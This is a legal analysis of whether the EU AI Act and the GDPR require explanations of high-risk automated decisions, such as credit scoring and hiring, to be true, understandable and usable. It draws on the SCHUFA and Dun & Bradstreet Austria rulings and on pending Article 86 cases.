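# Explanations of high-risk AI decisions under the EU AI Act: does the law require quality or only presence?

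## What the law says, and where "meaningful information" comes from

Two European Union laws require organisations to explain the automated systems behind decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs the processing of personal data. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they carry. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, grading students and credit scoring. It is an open question whether any explanation satisfies these duties or whether the explanation must be a good one.

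Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, uses it to assess a loan application and refuses the loan. Credit scoring counts as high-risk because, according to Recital 58 of the Act (adopted text, Council of the European Union), such systems determine people's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. The software company could explain the system to the bank in a manual covering what it is for, how accurate it was in testing, which groups of applicants it serves worse and how staff should read a score. It would write the manual once, before anyone applied. The bank could then give the applicant a separate explanation of the refusal, including what part the score played and which factors decided the outcome. The bank may have a thorough manual and still send the applicant a form letter, but if the manual is poor, the bank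 has little information to put in a better letter.

The AI Act calls the software company the *provider*, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The applicant is the *affected person*, the person the deployer makes a decision about, using the system's output. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

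The GDPR uses different terms from the AI Act because it regulates the processing of personal data, not products. A *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a *data subject* is the person the data describe. In the loan case, the bank is a controller and the applicant is a data subject. A credit agency that calculates the score can also be a controller, as it was in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a telephone company had turned down a customer.

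### Who owes what to whom

| Provision | Who must explain | To whom | What | In which words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 AI Act | Provider | Deployer | How the system works and performs, through its design and its instructions for use | Operation "sufficiently transparent"; information "concise, complete, correct and clear" |
| Article 86 AI Act | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision | "clear and meaningful explanations" |
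| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) GDPR | Controller | Data subject, without a request | The existence, logic, significance and envisaged consequences of automated decision-making | "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Controller | Data subject, on request | The same | The same |

Article 13 of the AI Act contains two duties. The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the system must come with *instructions for use* that cover a list of topics. Article 86 instead gives an individual a right against the deployer. Both articles still have their 2024 wording. The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 86*, which follow the consolidated Act as at 27 July 2026, mark no passage as changed by the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act.

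The GDPR provisions differ mainly in what triggers them. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person, for instance on a loan form, and Article 14(2)(g) when the data come from elsewhere, such as a credit register. Article 15(1)(h) applies when the person asks for the information. All three cover, at a minimum, fully automated decisions.

The GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" concerns how an automated system got from the applicant's data to a result, whereas the "clear and meaningful explanations" in Article 86 of the AI Act concern the decision and the system's role in it. Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's score, looks at their bank statements and then refuses the loan. The officer's own reasons may be among the "main elements" that the bank has to explain, and an explanation of the scoring model alone would leave them out.

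### Why a recital does not bind

Much of the argument about these duties relies on recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law that give the reasons for it. The AI Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles. Under the EU institutions' drafting manual, EUR-Lex's *Joint Practical Guide*, recitals should set out "the general philosophy of the act", while the articles contain the rights and obligations. The manual also keeps wishes and declarations out of the articles, so a reader can often tell a recital from an article by its verb. For example, in Recital 74 providers "are urged" to communicate performance figures without misleading statements, while in Article 13(2) the instructions "shall" include correct information.

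In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a preamble "has no binding legal force", and that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from an article or to read it in a way clearly contrary to its wording. German customs had reclaimed an export refund from a company that sold cheese to Yugoslavia, on the ground that the cheese was meant for processing. A recital described the refund rate as one for cheese intended for direct consumption, and the German court had asked whether that ruled out the refund.

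Although a recital cannot create a duty by itself, courts use recitals to identify an article's purpose when its wording allows more than one reading. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in Recital 71, yet the Court drew on that recital in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when it found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h). A recital can therefore settle what an ambiguous duty means, such as one that uses the word "meaningful".

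### Correcting the usual citation

Discussions of high-risk AI often cite Article 13 and Recital 48 of the AI Act for a duty to give people "meaningful information", and almost every part of that citation is wrong.

Article 13 does not use the word "meaningful", and it gives the affected person no right. The information it requires is only for deployers. The refused applicant cannot use the article to demand the instructions for use from the software company, or anything from the bank. She benefits indirectly, because a bank that cannot interpret a score cannot explain a refusal based on it.

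Recital 48 of the adopted Act instead concerns the classification of systems as high-risk. It treats the harm a system can do to fundamental rights as particularly relevant to that classification and lists those rights, from human dignity to good administration, with additions on children and the environment. The word "information" appears in the recital once, in "freedom of expression and information".

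Recital 72 belongs with Article 13. *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, a page in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide, lists Recitals 66 and 72 as the related recitals and omits Recital 48. Recital 72 comes close to the misquoted phrase, calling on providers to ensure that their documentation contains "meaningful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". But the standard is what deployers need and can be expected to know, so the word "meaningful" does not help an applicant.

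The exact phrase "meaningful information" appears in the AI Act's preamble, in Recital 59 on law enforcement. The recital describes the difficulty suspects have in obtaining such information about AI tools, and therefore in challenging the results in court, but it grants no remedy.

Recital 171 addresses the affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, which reproduces the official wording, the explanation should be clear and meaningful and should give "a basis on which the affected persons are able to exercise their rights". The quoted phrase has no counterpart in Article 86 itself, and much of the case for requiring quality relies on it. The recital is also narrower than the article, since it covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, while Article 86 says only "on the basis of the output".

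The stray "48" most likely comes from the numbering of the Commission's 2021 proposal. In that draft, which EU Monitor reproduces, Recital 47 dealt with opacity and the transparency owed to "users" (now deployers), and Recital 48 dealt with human oversight. The preamble grew during the negotiations, and these became Recitals 72 and 73. A writer who kept the old numbers would cite the adopted Recital 48, which covers neither subject. The old numbering explains only part of the mistake, because even the draft Recital 48 was about people's ability to oversee and override a system, and neither draft recital contained the word "meaningful". That word probably came from the GDPR, whose phrase "meaningful information" was already familiar.

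The Commission's 2021 draft contained no right to explanation. According to a contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decision-making, the right entered the Act through negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The negotiated text gave people a right "to request" explanations, but the adopted Article 86 gives them a right "to obtain" them, which is harder to satisfy by merely acknowledging a request.

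The correct citation for the provider's duty is therefore Article 13 of the AI Act with Recital 72, and the correct citation for the affected person's right is Article 86 with Recital 171. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" comes from the GDPR and needs a citation to it.

### Formal compliance, substantive compliance and the three tests

*Formal compliance* means that the required document or statement exists and covers the items listed in the provision. *Substantive compliance* means that it also fulfils the purpose of the duty, so it is true and its reader understands it and can use it. A reviewer can check formal compliance by comparing the document with a checklist, because Article 13(3) lists the contents of the instructions for use and Article 86 names two topics for the explanation. Checking substantive compliance also requires evidence from the system's records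 and from the people who have to read the explanation.

"Quality" is too vague a standard for judging an explanation, so it helps to ask separately whether the explanation is true, whether its reader can understand it, and whether its reader can act on it.

An explanation can pass any two of these and fail the third. Suppose the scoring system marked the applicant down mainly because its records showed four changes of address in two years, two of which were clerical errors. The bank might write that her income was too low. That letter is easy to follow and gives her something to work on, but it is false, and she will spend a year trying to earn more for no benefit. The bank might instead send the model's full formula with every weight and input value. This is true, and an expert could find the bad addresses in it, but hardly any applicant could. Or the bank might write that the scoring system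 rated her application below the minimum for approval. She would understand that but could not use it to discover the error in her file. Each letter discloses the role of the scoring system and offers something as the main element of the decision, so the bank could argue that each formally complies.

The same tests apply to the provider's explanation to the bank. An accuracy figure may be wrong for the kind of customers the bank has, or it may be in a form that loan officers cannot understand. Even if it is correct and they understand it, they may still be unable to tell from it when they should disregard a score.

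Of the three tests, understanding has the best support in the wording of the law. Article 13 of the AI Act requires information that is "clear" and "comprehensible to deployers", Article 86 requires "clear" explanations, and Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires an "intelligible" form and "clear and plain language". Only Article 13(2) of the AI Act explicitly requires truth, through the word "correct". Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" has an equivalent, so anyone who argues that a false explanation breaches them has to infer the requirement from "meaningful" or from the purpose of the right. That inference is not hard to defend, since a false account of a decision does not explain it.

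Legal support for the third test varies with the reader. For deployers, it comes from Article 13(1) of the AI Act, which ties transparency to their ability to use the output appropriately. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and they would use the explanation to do so. For Article 86 of the AI Act, the textual basis is a non-binding line in Recital 171 about exercising rights.

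What counts as acting on an explanation is unsettled. It can mean correcting the data, contesting the decision or getting a different result next time, and these need different information. The applicant with the wrong addresses needs to know which data the system used. An applicant whose file is accurate may instead want to know what would have to change before she applies again. The Austrian social ministry's manual for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), treats an explanation as often the precondition for claiming compensation or going to court. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further. It asks for EU guidelines under which an explanation would let consumers recognise violations of their fundamental rights, or breaches of the AI Act and other laws, so that they can complain. All three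 of the bank's letters would fall far short of that. To suspect discrimination, for example, an applicant usually needs some idea of how the system treats other people, which even a true and readable account of her own file does not contain.

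## Deciding which explanation duty applies to a decision

Six questions, taken in order, help determine which explanation an affected person can demand. They do not cover the provider's duty under Article 13 of the AI Act, which does not depend on any individual decision.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does Annex III of the AI Act list the system's use, outside point 2? | Go to 2 | Article 86 does not apply; go to 4 |
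| 2. Did the deployer decide "on the basis of" the system's output? | Go to 3 | Article 86 does not apply; go to 4 |
| 3. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights? | Article 86 covers the decision, subject to 5 and 6; go to 4 | Article 86 does not apply; go to 4 |
| 4. Did solely automated processing of personal data produce the decision, or a score that largely determined it, with legal or similarly significant effects? | The controller owes a GDPR explanation; if Article 86 also covers the decision, go to 5 | The GDPR right does not apply; if Article 86 covers the decision, go to 5 |
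| 5. Does the GDPR, or another EU law, already entitle the person to everything in Article 86? | Article 86 adds nothing | Article 86 covers the remainder; go to 6 |
| 6. Does EU or national law exempt this use or restrict the explanation? | The Article 86 duty shrinks or disappears | The deployer owes an Article 86 explanation |

The GDPR's explanation duty is not limited to a list of uses, so an online marketplace that automatically closes a seller's account may owe the seller an explanation even though Annex III of the AI Act does not mention such systems.

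### Whether Article 86 covers the decision

Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, covers the uses most likely to affect consumers, students and workers. These include admitting and grading students, filtering job applications, monitoring employees, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. Other entries concern biometrics, policing, migration, courts and elections. Article 86 excludes point 2, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure. The entries are narrow. For example, the list includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud, and health insurance but not car insurance.

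A system with a listed use is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) raises the concern that operators will use these exemptions for systems that should count as high-risk, and that affected people will lose their explanation as a result. Article 6(3) limits this risk because a listed system that profiles people always remains high-risk, and scoring an individual will usually involve profiling.

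Most commentators think the exemptions also apply under Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree when the provider's system falls outside the high-risk category from the start. But they would not let the deployer of a high-risk system avoid explaining a decision by arguing that it used the system only for a minor task. Otherwise, deployers could avoid the right to an explanation whenever they liked.

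The second question depends on the meaning of "on the basis of", and a deployer reluctant to give an explanation will cite Recital 171, which uses the narrower word "mainly". Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a wider reading, under which Article 86 covers any use of the system that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the result. They argue that a narrow reading would add almost nothing to the GDPR, and that the legislature cannot have meant to enact a right with no added effect. Their reading also better fits the wording of the article, which is binding. A deployer can ask whether a different score might have led its staff to a different decision. If so, it is safer to assume that Article 86 applies.

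Ending a benefit has legal effects, and refusing a loan or a job is likely to have similarly significant ones. According to AlgoSoc, courts will probably adopt the meaning these terms have in the GDPR. Minor disadvantages are harder to classify. Another reference to the Court of Justice, C-568/25 *Universal Versand*, concerns refused payment options. A shopper who may not pay by invoice can often still buy the goods by paying in advance, so the effect is less obviously significant than that of a refused loan.

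Article 86 adds that the person must "consider" the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer therefore cannot refuse an explanation merely because it thinks the decision was fair. It can still dispute whether the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect, because that part of the test does not depend on the person's opinion.

### When the GDPR applies: the *SCHUFA* judgment

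Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the GDPR right applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, uses personal data, and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Under 2018 guidance from the data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the "solely" condition just by having an employee approve every result. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, a human takes a decision out of Article 22 only if that person has both the training and the authority to depart from the system's proposal.

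The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose the individual factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly on" it, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* quotes the test.

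The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant. The bank would owe an explanation but would not know how the agency had calculated the score. After *SCHUFA*, the applicant can ask the agency directly for an explanation.

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". In the German case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan, which was clearly enough. For other organisations, the answer depends on what their staff actually do. If loan officers have overridden three out of 2,000 low scores, the bank will find it hard to claim that they make the decisions, regardless of its written procedure. If they regularly reach different results after examining the file, the score is one piece of evidence among several and the GDPR right probably does not apply.

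### What *SCHUFA* leaves for Article 86

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that *SCHUFA* removed much of the need for a separate right. Before the judgment, people had no clear claim when an employee nominally reviewed the output but tended to trust it, and Article 86 would have filled that gap. *SCHUFA* now brings many of those cases under the GDPR.

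That leaves decisions in which a person exercises real judgment with the system's help, probably the most common kind in hiring, education and public administration. AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role, which presupposes that the role can vary from advisory to decisive. A smaller group of cases involves no personal data. For example, a system might allocate shifts using aggregated or anonymised location data. The GDPR would not apply, but the result could still seriously affect a worker.

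The position is less clear when both laws apply. The words "to the extent" in Article 86(3) suggest that Article 86 still applies to anything the GDPR does not cover, though the provision could also be read as removing Article 86 altogether once the person has a GDPR right. For example, a bank might rely heavily on an agency's score but also have its own rule against lending to people in a probationary period at work. The agency's GDPR explanation will cover the score but not the rule. If the bank's refusal does not itself fall under the GDPR, a right to hear about the rule would most naturally come from Article 86. If the bank automates the whole process, the GDPR explanation will probably cover nearly everything, and the bank can avoid the problem by writing one letter that meets both provisions.

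Like the GDPR, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive can displace Article 86. Its Article 18(8) gives consumer loan applicants a right to a "clear and comprehensible" explanation when the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. National laws implementing the directive have had to apply since 20 November 2026. The right applies even when the processing is not solely automated, so it covers many of the loan decisions that the GDPR leaves to Article 86.

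Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. These are most likely in policing, border control and fraud investigation, where an authority may say that an explanation would help people evade checks. To rely on an exception or restriction, the authority needs to identify the legal rule that restricts the explanation, and a general preference for secrecy is not enough.

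### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The GDPR duties apply now, but the position under the AI Act is less certain because of how the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems (including Article 13) and the main duties of providers and deployers. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, which Article 86 does not cover, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

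Article 86 is in none of those sections. The European Commission lists it in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", and the Act as a whole became applicable on 2 August 2026. The consolidated *Article 113* lists the exceptions to that date, and Chapter IX is not among them. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also describes the general date as unchanged and the postponement as limited to individual obligations and certain categories of system. On this literal reading, people have been able to demand Article 86 explanations since 2 August 2026.

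The opposing argument is that the right has nothing to apply to. Article 86 concerns decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and a system becomes high-risk through Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. In 2025, the Council of the European Union published a working document on the Omnibus proposal that answers a question about what postponement would mean for Article 86. It says that while Section 1 does not apply, Article 6 does not apply either, so no AI system counts as high-risk. The document predates the final text and does not bind a court, but it is the closest thing to an official view and may explain why nobody thought it necessary to postpone Article 86 expressly.

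The rule on older systems is another obstacle to the literal reading. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to "operators" (which includes deployers) of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system in use today predates December 2027, so a bank could argue that it currently owes no Article 86 explanation for any of them. The literal reading would also start the right 16 months before the rules that make it workable, which would be odd. Until Article 13 applies, a deployer has no right under the Act to the instructions that would help it explain the output, and until Article 26(11) applies, it need not tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them.

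The second answer therefore seems stronger, although no court has confirmed it. A deployer that receives an Article 86 request today should first check whether the GDPR or consumer credit law applies. If neither does, refusing is defensible but carries some risk, and a voluntary explanation may well cost less than a dispute.

Article 111(2) will continue to matter after 2027. In recital 39 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that the decisive date is when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the market. A bank that buys a scoring product in 2029 could therefore be outside Article 86 if the vendor first sold that product in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. Parliament and Council present this as relief for providers, so a court might hesitate to use it to deny an individual's right against a deployer, but the article itself refers to "operators",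 a term that includes deployers. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of the system's age.

Two further documents could change this analysis. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, said in a joint opinion of January 2026 that the EDPB was writing guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and that these would appear later that year.

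A separate Commission proposal would amend the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The GDPR currently permits such a decision where it is necessary for a contract, which invites the objection that a human could have made it instead. The proposal would let a company rely on contractual necessity even then, according to *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of presentation slides. That would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not in itself remove the duty to explain them. Negotiations are under way, according to the slides. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, last updated on 28 October, still expects further changes from the two omnibus initiatives. For now, the existing Article 22 and *SCHUFA* still apply.

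### The first cases on Article 86

The first references to the Court of Justice on Article 86 come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria and are unlikely to settle much. In the first, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the customer replied that the company's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision-making system subject to Article 86(1). The court sent 17 questions, which appear in the official notice, the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). They include whether customers may learn which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice, whether a judge may demand the source code, and whether a customer should bear legal costs when the company explained the calculation only after suing him.

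The case is poorly suited to answering these questions. Annex III does not list telephone billing, so the Court could resolve the Article 86 points without saying what an explanation must contain. The Bulgarian court made a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because the Bulgarian court had not supplied enough information (CJEU, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). A national court has to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU provisions relate to the national law in the case. The dismissal therefore decided nothing about Article 86. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, still treated the original reference as undecided in May 2026. Anyone citing it can check the Court's register for its current status.

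The remaining case, C-245/25 *DZI*, is a dispute between two insurers that EU Law Radar listed as pending in August 2026. A court-appointed expert had prepared a report using software that generates automated results or uses elements of AI. Several of the ten questions ask how much of the software's working the expert must explain, and whether it is enough that he checked the results against his own knowledge. But Annex III covers systems that assist a judicial authority, and an expert is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading Article 86 does not apply to his software.

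The last two questions in *DZI* may be more useful. The Bulgarian court asks whether a national court can seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. An answer could help with contracts and benefits that begin before the start dates and continue after them. Smith thinks neither *DZI* nor the first *Yettel* reference can succeed on Article 86 for now, and sees problems in both besides their timing.

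### Three decisions

A bank's website automatically rejects a loan application within seconds, and no employee sees it. Annex III lists credit scoring, the refusal follows from the output, and its effect is significant, so the first three answers are yes. The fourth is also yes, which settles which duty applies for now, because the applicant can already demand an explanation from the bank under the GDPR. If she is a consumer, she also has her right under credit law. Article 86 would add little to these existing rights.

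If an outside agency supplied the score, under *SCHUFA* the agency must explain it if the bank draws strongly on it, and the bank must explain its own automated refusal. Article 86 fits this arrangement badly because it is written for cases where the organisation using the system also takes the decision. Here the agency runs the system and the bank decides, and the bank might argue that it only buys a score.

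An employer receives 400 applications for a post. Software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 30 and interviews six people. Annex III lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, and the employer has used the ranking to decide whom to consider. The other 370 candidates have a strong claim to an explanation under the GDPR, because nobody read their applications and the ranking alone eliminated them. A candidate rejected after an interview probably does not, if the recruiter formed her own view. That candidate would need to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. On the better reading, the candidate cannot use it before December 2027, and cannot use it even then if the employer's software is an older model with an unchanged design.

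**A caseworker using a benefits risk score.** A welfare office scores recipients for the risk of overpayment. A caseworker investigates those with high scores, examines their bank records and stops one man's benefit. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim them. AlgoSoc gives a similar example, fraud detection followed by a human investigation, as a typical case outside the GDPR right. The right probably doesn't apply here either if the caseworker really weighed the evidence.

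Whether Article 86 applies is less clear here than in the recruiter's case. The office could argue that it stopped the benefit because of the bank records and used the score only to select the file. That might succeed, because Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. The man has a better argument on Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading, particularly if the caseworker could see the score while assessing his records, since it could then have influenced her judgment. The office would also have to check whether a national rule restricts explanations of fraud controls. If it already uses the system and does not significantly change the design, it may have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, the man would have to rely on any duty to give reasons that national administrative law imposes on the office.

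## Whether the law requires a good explanation or any explanation

Under the GDPR, a company can break the law by giving a bad explanation. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain what its system did with a person's data, in a form the person can understand. No court has yet decided what standard Article 86 of the AI Act sets. The argument for applying the GDPR standard is good but has gaps, partly because Article 86 often concerns decisions made by humans.

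### The 2017 dispute over the GDPR

Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, researchers and journalists often wrote that it would give people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it would give people only a "right to be informed", meaning limited information about how a system works in general.

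They distinguished explanations by subject and by timing. An explanation of *system functionality* covers a system's general logic, such as the criteria it uses and how it sorts cases. An explanation of a *specific decision* covers the reasons for one result, such as how much each item in the person's file counted. Before a decision (*ex ante*), a company can explain only system functionality, because there is no result yet. After the decision (*ex post*), it can explain either.

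Wachter and colleagues used credit scoring as an example. Before a woman applies for a loan, the lender can tell her what types of data the system considers and that her score may affect her interest rate. Once the system has scored her, the lender can also tell her the score, the data behind it and the weight of each item. They accepted that the GDPR required the general explanation but denied that it required the explanation of her own score.

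Wachter and colleagues looked for a wider right to explanation in the GDPR. Article 22(3) lists safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, including human intervention and the right to contest, but only Recital 71 mentions an explanation. The European Parliament had wanted to put the right to an explanation in the article, while the Council's draft put it in the recital, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislature had deliberately left it out of the article.

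Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to inform people around the time it obtains their data, which is normally before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 is harder to reconcile with the argument that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a specific decision, because a person can make an access request at any time, including after a decision. Proponents of that argument replied that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and that the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to future effects.

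They also relied on practice under the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people access to the "logic involved" in automated processing. French and British law let companies keep the exact weights secret. Germany had added a separate right to hear the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision, which would have been unnecessary if "logic involved" already covered those reasons. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in a case against SCHUFA that people could learn which data had gone into a score, but not the weights, the formula or the comparison groups.

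This evidence was weaker than it looked. The German court had not treated the score as an automated decision, because a human made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice took a different view of such scores in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Austrian practice was inconsistent. In 2007 the Data Protection Commission said that people could learn the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets, though it did not have to decide the point. Wachter and colleagues conceded that the wording of Article 15 did not settle the matter, and that courts might later read a right to explanation into the safeguards.

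Later that year, Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that the debate had neglected the word "meaningful". Articles 13 to 15 concern the rights of the data subject, so the information must be meaningful to her, and she probably has no technical training. Selbst and Powles proposed judging an explanation by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, it should let her exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim.

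They chose this test because a right to contest a decision gives a judge something to measure the explanation against. They agreed that an explanation also has value in itself because it respects a person's autonomy. But nobody can easily say how much explanation autonomy requires, and a concrete interest such as trade secrecy tends to outweigh a vague one.

Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between system functionality and specific decisions. A trained machine-learning model generally gives the same output for the same input and has no special rules for one person's case, so someone who fully understood the model and had an applicant's data could work out her result. A list of the model's inputs without their weights might help her find an error in her file, but it would explain very little. Selbst and Powles are right about the technology, but a company can still give only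 a vague general account. The legal question is whether such an account is "meaningful".

They did not want the law to prescribe a format. They thought even requiring every explanation to name the principal factors was too rigid, because it might rule out complex systems that a company could usefully explain in another way. They also left open whether each person needs a tailored explanation or general information is enough if she can use it.

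### A refused phone contract

The case that largely settled the dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

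The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at its prediction. The ruling became final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused. It said the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling.

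The agency's answer also seemed to be false. The score it reported to CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down based on the agency's assessment. The Vienna Administrative Court, which heard her case against the city, saw clear signs that the agency's information contradicted the facts.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The expert set a minimum of 25 comparable cases, according to Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as Advocate General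 (a member of the Court of Justice who advises the judges before they decide).

The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice. It asked, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can tell from it whether it is accurate. The Vienna court feared that otherwise any controller could supply false information and the right would be useless.

### How the Court read "meaningful"

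The CJEU began with the wording of the GDPR, which differs between language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that stress importance. The English "meaningful" and the German "aussagekräftig" can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot pick the least demanding one. Selbst and Powles had already used the German, French and Dutch versions to argue for a flexible test based on use.

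The Court then considered the context and confirmed that explanations of automated decisions must meet Article 12(1) of the GDPR, which requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". An explanation that is complete but that the recipient cannot understand therefore does not comply.

According to the Court, people have this right chiefly so that they can express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, as Article 22(3) allows. They cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. By including the result, the Court rejected the view that the GDPR only requires an explanation of how the system works.

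The two distinctions still have some use. A bank cannot explain a refusal in the privacy notice it gives an applicant before assessing her. It can describe the system in general terms there, and explain her own result when she asks under Article 15 of the GDPR.

The Court also required the controller to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". This phrase adds a requirement of truth that the GDPR's text lacks, so a clear description of a method the controller had not used would not be enough. In CK's case, if the agency's real profiling had produced a different result from the one it reported to her, the agency had to explain the difference and show how it had reached the real result.

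The Court also rejected the "mere communication" of a complex mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step in the process, because it considered neither concise and intelligible enough. But the word "mere" suggests that a company may attach a formula to a readable explanation, and Richard de la Tour had expressly said that controllers may volunteer technical details as long as they also give such an explanation.

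The person must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. A company cannot avoid this by saying that its system is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

All three letters imagined earlier for the refused loan applicant would fail this standard if the bank had automated the refusal. The letter that attributes the refusal to her low income describes principles the system did not apply. The letter that gives the full formula is the "mere communication" that the Court rejected. The letter that reports only a score below the minimum does not identify the data the system used, so she cannot find the wrong addresses in her file.

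### What the Court did not grant

CK won on the principle, but the Court did not endorse the expert's list.

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | What the Court decided |
|---|---|
| The personal data the agency used | She must be able to understand which data the agency used, and she can check the data under her general right of access |
| The mathematical formula | The GDPR does not necessarily require it, and the formula alone would not be enough |
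| Her value on each factor and the intervals behind it | The Court set no fixed list, but the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied |
| Other people's scores, for comparison | She has no automatic right to them; where the agency claims protection, an authority or court examines the material and decides what she may see |

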